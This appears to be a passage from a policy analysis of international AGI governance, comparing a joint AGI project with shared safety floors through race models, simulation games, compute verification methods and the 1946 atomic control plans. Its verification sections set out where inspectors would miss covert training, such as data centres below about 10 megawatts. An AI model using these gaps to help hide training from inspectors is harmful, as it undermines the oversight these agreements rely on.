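A project far ahead of every rival could become more powerful than the governments that set it up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If AI took over AI research and improved very quickly, the board might control a system able to run most of the economy, build an army and disarm other states. The first project to reach AGI could then become a world government, even if nobody intended it.

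Forethought cites this danger in arguing for a coalition of democracies over a single government. Each member would fear the others and so insist on checks, and if one became authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. Forethought is less concerned about leaving out most of the world. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. This reasoning treats each tenfold increase as equally valuable, which people in the excluded countries have little reason to accept.

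Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) judged that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Separate companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell their best systems widely. A single project would expose its own misconduct and sell its best systems widely only while its rules required it. Forethought saw no plan with strong enough safeguards and asked what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful.

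MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided model weights partly address the risk of concentrated power, and his draft treaty would forbid making the AI loyal to one country or person. But many of the smaller founding countries depend on the United States for their defence, so they might hesitate to shut down its data centres in a dispute. The safeguards make the project less dangerous than one run by a single government, but it would still concentrate more power than several competing companies would.

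### Slow decisions and theft

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) objects that international organisations are often slow and that none runs a frontier AI project. A treaty could take years, and a bureaucratic project might lose its lead or make dangerous mistakes.

Intelsat is the best evidence that countries can agree on a joint project quickly. Its founders kept the group small and left hard questions for later. MacAskill's plan does the same, and it would let the United States settle everyday matters alone. But Intelsat still took two years, more than three times the average American lead over China. The other members would also have no real say in the decisions that the United States made alone to save time.

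It is also unclear whether one project would be harder to steal from than several. Governments would have fewer security systems to defend and could assign their best experts to them. But the project would be a much more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. A large enough project could also have more staff and buildings to guard than the companies it replaced. Forethought adds that governments could require strong security from separate companies too.

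Sharing control makes theft harder to prevent. Putting data centres in several countries makes it difficult for the United States to seize the project, but it also gives thieves more places to target. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the wartime Manhattan Project as evidence that a large programme can keep secrets, because about 130,000 people worked on it while the public knew nothing. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb, and an AI project would most need to prevent theft by a rival state.

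### A project that leaves out China

A coalition of American allies might make the race with China worse. Forethought warned in 2024 that China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The coalition's lead might not grow, and even if it did, leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

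MacAskill tries to reduce the danger by inviting China to invest and offering benefits to countries that stay out. The weakest part of this offer is the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. China would have to give up frontier AI first, then trust its rivals to keep their word after they had built AI it could not defend itself against. The features that could attract the United States would also alarm China. For example, MacAskill tells American readers that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI".

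The alternative is to admit China from the start, as the US-China laboratory and MAGIC would. This would remove the most dangerous rivalry, but it would give an authoritarian government a share of control. The other members would also have to share sensitive technology with a country they now accuse of stealing it. MacAskill expects that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

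### Regulated companies instead

Instead of forming a joint project, governments could leave development to private companies and regulate them well. In MacAskill's comparison, an international project is more likely to gain a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with loss of control. It would probably also have better security, but private companies would spread power more widely and innovate more. How much a government gains by merging the companies depends on how well it could regulate them as competitors.

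Bostrom proposes a version of private development with some of the project's benefits. People and governments anywhere could buy shares in the leading AI companies, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. China could then profit from American success, which might make it less willing to risk a race. Bostrom also prefers relying on property law, which courts have enforced for centuries, to relying on an untried institution. But he accepts that if several companies compete, one may sell a harmful product that another withholds. His plan also needs government safety rules, which would apply only within the host country unless states agree on them.

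MacAskill favours the joint project only tentatively. He worries about concentrated power, poor decisions and how unusual the arrangement would be. In his notes, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that automated AI research will speed up progress less than he had feared, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work that it does not expect to continue.

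### The ban inside the project

A joint project ends racing only if nobody outside it builds frontier AI. If a member state keeps its own frontier developer, that developer can skip safety and take business from the project, so the payoff of 4 in the example is available again. If a rival state keeps building frontier AI, the project has to race it much as a single country would. A joint project therefore has to include an international rule against outside development, so it can't replace one.

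Several of the proposals include such a rule. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, says a worldwide limit on computing power would let MAGIC avoid a race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining an allied project with national regulation, an inspection agency and a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allies would start with a pilot, expand it, merge their remaining projects into it and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

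A project might not need a legal ban if it got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Goldstein and Salib rely on this, and MacAskill allows for it. But such a project could slow down only until its lead ran out, so it would have to build AI quickly to be careful later. An effective ban would let it take as long as it needed.

The ban would need much of what a multinational floor needs, including a threshold, a way to check who is training large models, and a penalty. MacAskill's penalty of lost trade is close to the floor's import rule. A total ban would be easier to check in one respect, because an inspector would only have to establish whether a large training run had taken place, not whether the model was safe. But it would demand more of governments, since a country that accepts a floor can keep its frontier developers.

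MacAskill's own plan gives up some of this simplicity. Under the draft treaty, members could train models above the limit if the project approved and could verify that the models were not learning to automate AI research. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he suggests giving the project a monopoly only on large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other dangerous abilities such as engineering pathogens. Companies could still build powerful AI for forecasting or policy advice. He expects industry to resist this less and excluded countries to have less reason to race.

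He concedes that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. Inspectors would also have to measure each large model's capabilities at intervals during training, using the same unreliable tests that a floor of common safety rules would depend on.

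## Whether fewer competitors would make development safer

The argument for a joint project depends on the assumption that developers take more care when they have fewer rivals. Merging developers could be worth the risk of concentrating power, but only if this effect is strong and common rules would not achieve as much. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, because there have been few real races to build anything this dangerous.

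### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by cutting its safety level to 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.7.

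The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.5, there is an even chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

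Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but it makes winning worth less because disaster becomes more likely. Suppose there are n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, where µ is the maximum capability. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where s is the level of safety and e is enmity. But the cut also adds d to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it already had a 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety. With three teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses safety of two-thirds, and the risk of disaster is one-third.

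The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks for the same maximum capability and enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut back on safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close.

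When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, the gap in capability between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s and lead L, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − L, so winning is worth roughly s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = L/e, so the leader can choose that much safety without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of only 0.3.

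More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the maximum capability is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), supports the usual result that more teams increase the risk. In that model, when an industry with fixed resources splits into more developers, more of those resources go into speed.

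### Merging rivals or binding them

Suppose the three teams are the United States, an American ally and China, and each knows only its own capability. If all three compete, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If all three merge, the single team has nobody to beat, chooses complete safety and causes no disaster. If only the United States and its ally merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 33 per cent.

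A safety floor leaves all three teams in the race but limits how far they can cut safety. If every team must choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the winner's risk of disaster cannot exceed 10 per cent, no matter how many teams there are. In this example, any floor above 0.67 is safer than the allies' merger.

Reducing enmity also lowers the risk more than the allies' merger does in this case. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with three teams drops from 50 to 25 per cent. Governments might reduce enmity somewhat by sharing the benefits of AI or promising not to use it against one another, as some of the project designs propose. They could do either without merging developers.

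The allies may also gain less by merging than the model predicts, because it sets the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. The United States and its allies presumably fear one another's success less than they fear China's, so their merger would remove the mildest rivalry. But any increase in their lead would let them take more safety precautions.

The zero risk under a worldwide project depends on the assumption that a developer willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. A real monopoly could still misjudge a danger. A safety level of 0.9 is also much harder to require by law than to assume in a model, because regulators cannot yet measure a system's probability of disaster.

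The strongest argument for fewer developers is that any of them could lose control of a system. The original model omits this risk because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If every developer operates at a safety floor of 0.9, meaning a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five. A floor limits the risk from each developer, while a merger also reduces the number of developers taking it. The merger's advantage shrinks if the developers all use the same methods, since they would then tend to fail together, or if the merged project runs as many dangerous experiments as its members did.

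A minimum safety level that binds only the leading country can reduce the risk of disaster but make that country lose the race. Suppose all capabilities are public, the leader has 1.5, its rival has 1.2 and enmity is 1. Without rules, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If its government requires 0.9, the leader's score falls to 0.6 (1.5 minus 0.9), and the rival can win with safety just below 0.6. The risk falls to a little over 40 per cent because the rival no longer has to abandon all its precautions to compete. But at this level of enmity, losing the race is as bad for the leading country as a disaster, so its government may not want to impose the rule even though it would make the world safer.

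### When openness makes a race more dangerous

In the original model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. By their formula, a state that outscores its rival by 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 10. States usually take more risks in a decisive race, because cutting safety improves their chance of winning more.

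Luck also changes the effect of openness. When two states reveal their capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut their precautions. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate, with an enmity of 0.9, openness makes the race safer if decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous if it is higher. When luck may decide the outcome, a state has less reason to cut precautions in response to a close rival.

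Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness also spurred the United States on in the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. These examples fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They give only two others, South Africa's secret nuclear weapons and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four cases cannot test the theory.

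This matters for a safety floor because verification requires states to reveal something about their work. The warnings about openness come from models in which states have made no agreement and use what they learn only to compete. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Inspectors might avoid both problems by reporting whether a developer kept to a limit on training without saying how good its models are.

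States may not have much choice about openness. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make states more secretive and to make it harder for the United States and China to work together on essential safety research.

### When safety research backfires

Safety research can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology early or wait until they understand its risks better. Suppose the most powerful version of a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, and two rival states both settle for a weaker version with a 5 per cent chance. If researchers cut the risk of the powerful version to 12 per cent, both states may switch to it, raising the risk they take from 5 to 12 per cent. Research can have this effect only if the states were holding back; if they were already using the powerful version,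 it would cut their risk from 20 to 12 per cent. A safety standard that barred the powerful version until its risk fell below 5 per cent would prevent the increase.

A lagging country's behavior depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. In the same model, a weak or only moderately hostile state does not use the dangerous technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is only slightly behind may risk using it, and becomes more careful if it draws level. This complicates the case for chip controls, which might leave China close enough to compete but too far behind to win safely.

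*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result with human players. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. But the game was simplified, and a government would have far more to lose.

Helping a rival catch up might reduce the risk, though few governments would want to do it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Under some conditions, both sides would keep the bargain out of self-interest. It would bind them without merging their developers, but whether it would work depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

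### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask why two countries would accelerate AGI development. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. Each country chooses either a steady pace or a faster one with fewer precautions. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to finish first. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from a catastrophe.

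Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If both countries hold steady, each gets 60 on average. A country that accelerates alone gets 80 minus the loss from catastrophe. If that loss is 10, it gets 70, so it does better by accelerating. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each gets 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two developers in the payoff example.

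If the cost is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so a country does better to stay steady if its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, staying steady yields 10 and accelerating yields 30. Both countries may therefore race even though each would prefer that neither did. Abraham and colleagues conclude that agreeing about the danger is not enough, because each country must also be able to check what the other is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma.

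The incentive to join a race depends heavily on the assumption that once one country accelerates, the other can do so without adding to the danger. If accelerating caused the second country more than 20 in additional harm, it would do better to keep a steady pace even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Two careless developers could easily be more dangerous than one, as they were in that example.

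In this model, merging gives the countries no more than an agreement with reliable verification would. Two countries that both stay steady get 60 each, the same as if they merged and split the total of 120 equally. Any advantage of a merger would have to come from things the model omits, such as better cooperation on safety research or fewer secrets to check.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. A country can then punish another for cheating by accelerating in later rounds. This threat may deter cheating even where a country would gain from accelerating if there were only one round. The threat is stronger when AGI seems far away, because more rounds probably remain, so agreements would be harder to sustain as AGI approached.

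### One Western project

In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if all Western AGI projects became one. They reason, without a formal model, that having fewer projects would reduce the incentive to cut safety. They doubt the gain would be large, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could limit racing if companies stayed separate.

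Competition can also make companies more careful. A company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or it may search their systems for faults. It may build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Customers can probably judge whether a chatbot gives reliable answers, but would find it much harder to judge whether its developer might lose control of a future model. Competition is therefore a weaker safeguard against the dangers that most concern governments.

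A merger's effect on the race with China would depend mainly on the American lead. The lead might not grow if China merged its own developers in response, and China might carry out its merger more efficiently than the West. Fewer separate Western teams might also produce fewer new ideas.

Even if the lead did grow, a more hostile rival could cancel the benefit in the first model. With public capabilities, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 allow the leader to choose a safety level of 0.8. If the merger lengthens the lead to 0.6 but frightens the rival and raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.75.

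Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would intensify the race between the United States and China, though their main objection is that it would concentrate power. They call their analysis a rough research note and say nobody should be very confident that centralising would help. Their doubts are about a project that excludes China, so they do little to weaken the case for a worldwide one.

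### The Intelligence Rising games

Simulation games can include things that equations leave out, such as elections, spying and broken promises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data to build AI that would transform society.

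The companies in the games often stressed safety to governments but gave it less priority internally. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Several teams often finished at about the same time. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events.

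Good outcomes in the games almost always required rivals to coordinate, but players usually cooperated only when governments stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even then, deception was common. The games offer some support for centralising companies within a country, but they also suggest that rival states would find it hard to trust one another whether they chose a merger or common rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see agreements that protect each state's independence as critical to success, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement.

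The evidence for these patterns is what the game's three senior facilitators recalled under structured questioning by an independent specialist. They do not report how often most of the patterns occurred. The designers also wrote the rules of the race and wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so some patterns may reflect their own expectations. Players also face no real consequences for decisions such as ordering a missile strike.

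The models have a different weakness, which is that they treat each government as a single decision-maker that knows what it wants and weighs the odds correctly. In the games, American elections disrupted long-term policy, and in reality a president, an army and a company may each have a different idea of what losing would mean. RAND's model also assumes that the two countries agree about the danger, though the American and Chinese governments may not. Nobody has measured the enmity between them or how decisive the AI race is, so readers can use the percentages to compare remedies under stated assumptions, but not to forecast the probability of a disaster.

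## Whether cheating would be detected and punished

Common safety rules lower the risk of disaster only if developers follow them, and a joint project ends a race only if nobody keeps racing in secret. A government that secretly breaks an agreement could move faster than those that comply. Whether it tries will depend on how likely the others are to catch it, how soon, and what they can do about it.

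### How likely detection has to be

In the payoff example, a country gets 8 when both countries are careful and 11.5 when it alone skips safety, so it gains 3.5 by cheating. Suppose the other members impose a penalty of 10 on any country they catch. If they catch it with probability p, cheating yields 11.5 − 10p on average, which is less than 8 only when p is above 35 per cent. In general, to deter cheating, the probability of being caught has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the penalty.

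The more a state gains by cheating, the more likely detection must be to deter it. If being ahead also brings 3.5 in security, a state gains 7 by cheating, and with a penalty of 10 the others need a 70 per cent chance of catching it. If it gains 12, the same penalty cannot deter it even when detection is certain.

These figures assume that a country keeps the gain from cheating. If other countries catch it early enough to stop the project, it loses the gain and also suffers the penalty. To deter cheating, the probability of being caught then only has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

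| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Detection needed if the others stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 35% | 26% |
| 7 | 70% | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 47% |
| 12 | No probability is enough | 55% |

Detection cannot deter cheating if it comes after the race is decided, however certain it is, because the winner may by then have AI that lets it ignore trade bans and threats. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a secret project in each month that it runs. Their chance of catching it before it finishes is 19 per cent if it takes two months and 34 per cent if it takes four. Deterring a state that would gain 3.5 from cheating requires a 26 per cent chance, so the inspections would deter a four-month project but not a two-month one.

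The other members must also be willing to act on what they find. If they have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time and a 50 per cent chance of then agreeing to punish it, the chance of punishment is 25 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating for any gain in the table. Governments can improve these odds by agreeing on the punishment in advance, as the import rule requires. But the penalty of 10 is heavy because it equals everything a developer earns in the example, while an import ban takes away only export income.

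Sabotage would be a harsher penalty. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat works only if governments can see into each other's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting a rival government in. A safety floor that made developers guard their models well against theft would therefore weaken this deterrent.

### What each arrangement has to check

Under a safety floor, countries keep their frontier developers, so someone has to check that each developer ran the required tests and protected its model. A developer might give the testers a weaker model than the one it uses. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt frontier development, suggests that secure hardware could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Today's tests cannot certify that a model is safe, so inspectors would learn only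 that the developer had followed the rules.

Under mutual recognition, a government needs evidence about a foreign regulator. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, call this indirect verification because a domestic institution stands between the government doing the checking and the developer. They expect governments to prefer direct verification when checking others but indirect verification when being checked, because it protects their secrets. The certification scheme for a multinational floor is also indirect.

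Without any new technology, a visiting team can find out how many testers a regulator employs, whether it ever rejects a model, and whether others can reproduce its results. But an honest and competent regulator may not know about a project that its own government has hidden from it. Recognition is therefore the easiest arrangement to check, but the least able to expose a government that cheats deliberately. The penalty is withdrawal of recognition, which matters little to a country that does not plan to sell the hidden model.

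Members of a joint project need to check how it uses their money, chips and staff, which they can do from inside the project. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify an agreement to pool resources today, as they have done in earlier shared institutions such as the European Coal and Steel Community. If the project is to be the only one of its kind, its members must also establish that nobody is training a frontier model elsewhere.

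To detect cheating, states would need to verify compliance with rules about the use of data centres. Harack and colleagues judge this impossible today but achievable after five years of serious effort. A common safety floor depends on the same verification tools, although inspectors would have to determine something harder than whether a large training run took place.

Military AI is harder to verify under any arrangement. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies will not let a rival inspect them. Large military models that run in data centres would be easier to check than weapons in the field.

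### What inspectors can find today

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades methods by technical readiness. High means no technical obstacle remains, medium means the method needs significant work before use, and low means it has no working prototype. The grades are the MIRI researchers' own preliminary estimates and do not consider whether a government would agree to the method.

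| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip shipments | Who received new chips | High |
| Periodic data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | High |
| Whistleblowers | Secret work that staff know about | High |
| Inspection of safety and security practices | Whether a developer follows its procedures | Medium |
| Location tracking built into chips | Where each chip is | Low |
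| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip is doing | Low |

Investigators could start with chip records, because the supply chain runs through a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three firms that supply fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could name the owner of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites.

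Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, a data centre uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. This estimate comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government is actively hiding it.

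Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the threshold in the agreement. If each of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the site would reach the MAGIC proposal's limit of 10^24 operations in three days. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a month and Illinois's 10^26 in under ten months, but would need about eight years to reach the 10^27 in MacAskill's draft treaty. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one, although it leaves more powerful models unregulated.

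MIRI says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at known sites almost immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes many people and cannot show what happens between visits. Exporters could supplement inspections with cheaper checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by video and asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. Governments could try these methods under existing export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

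Most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one, so seeing a chip does not reveal which it is doing. Training tends to leave a distinctive pattern in a data centre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among permitted work. Over a long run, the meter caught most attempts within a day, which would be soon enough to stop a project that needs months.

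Other results are less encouraging. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing a determined cheat could hide, though the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the operator's declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test on one chip that caught nearly all hidden training, but only when the recordings of permitted work used for comparison were complete and had not been falsified. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work across a large data centre run by a hostile government.

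Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments miss, such as an order to falsify a safety test. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up checks based on interviews and staff access fairly quickly, but would not rely on them alone to verify an agreement. People can lie, and inspectors can pass secrets to their own governments. Whistleblowing is presumably also rarer in countries that punish it severely, so it would be more likely to expose cheating by democracies than by their rivals.

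Monitoring built into chips could replace much of this work, but it would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and sell enough of them to replace the old ones. Governments would also have to trust that the chips contained no hidden means of spying. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

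### Checking the work without seeing the model

A government may want to prove that its developers are careful without showing a rival how they build their models. Harack and colleagues propose a way to do this.

Inspectors from both countries examine the developer's data centre and then monitor it, so that nobody can add equipment unnoticed. As the computers work, they produce a short code for each batch of data. Both countries keep these codes, which reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.

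The developer then encrypts the data and sends them to a second data centre in a neutral country. Both sides have inspected this centre and guard it together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, and run software that both sides have read. The software might check whether the model the developer released is the same one it tested for biological risks. Both governments learn the answer, and the computers erase the data.

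If this worked, a rival could check a particular model directly without getting a copy of it. That would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and inspection that makes a multinational minimum safety standard hard to police. Countries that recognise each other's tests could use the same method for spot checks.

The codes could come from security features that some advanced chips already have, or from recording devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, if governments made a focused effort. Nearly a year later, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gave a schematic design for a device that would record traffic in and out of a data centre. MIRI warned in March 2026 that the security features in existing chips might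 not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

The neutral data centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of its security problems. The method also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. It works badly for AI systems that use the internet, because information can pass in and out in too many ways.

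A cruder option is to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot determine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes this and would have inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. This needs little new technology, but it suits a ban on frontier development better than a safety floor, which is meant to let careful developers continue.

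### A host that seizes the data centres

A joint project creates a form of cheating that the other arrangements do not, because the country hosting its data centres could send in soldiers to seize them. Harack and colleagues say every verification scheme has to assume that a host can do this.

If the host of a joint project seized it, the other members would certainly notice, so deterrence depends entirely on whether the penalty exceeds what the host gains. If the project is worth 12 to the host and the other members can impose a penalty of only 10, the host gains by seizing it. It might gain more, because the AI it seized could help it resist the penalty.

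The members can instead reduce the prize. If half the chips were in other countries, and the prize fell in proportion, seizure would be worth 6 and a penalty of 10 would deter it. This is partly why MacAskill proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States, along with using shutdown switches and dividing the model weights. Even a host that gets a complete copy of the model needs chips to run it.

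Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move computing power into neutral countries gradually and in step with each other. A country that left the agreement would lose the chips it had placed abroad, and this loss would grow as more chips moved. The neutral host could also seize the chips, though a small country would find it hard to resist the powers that owned them. Each side might also keep the right to erase the data centre's memory without the other's consent. This would guard against theft but let one angry member destroy shared work.

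Minimum safety rules shared by several states do not put all the members' best AI in one place, so no host country could take it. A member can leave, but it takes only its own developers with it.

### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments had a similar argument about inspection and international ownership after the Second World War. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and expected others to learn how to make them. In January 1946 its secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, did most of the work. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. The government published the findings, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that March.

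The advisers judged that it would not be enough for each country to run its own atomic industry, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a legal plant. Inspection would require a very large staff with intrusive powers, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police. Governments would also keep building up their plants in case the agreement collapsed, and this rivalry would undermine the agreement.

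The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium, own and run the dangerous plants, and license countries to do safer work such as research with small reactors. Inspection would become much simpler because no country could legally run its own enrichment plant, so finding one would prove a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert other countries, which would still have plants on theirs.

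Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and objected to international control of its industry.

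The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent, and the talks stalled. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin had begun an urgent bomb programme before Baruch spoke, so better terms probably would not have persuaded him.

Governments eventually adopted a system close to the one the advisers had rejected. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept their own reactors and fuel plants. The agency's inspectors use measurements, cameras and environmental samples to check that no nuclear material is missing.

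The advisers' worry proved justified in Iraq, which secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited its declared sites. The scale of the programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in 1992, but punishment failed to stop the country from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

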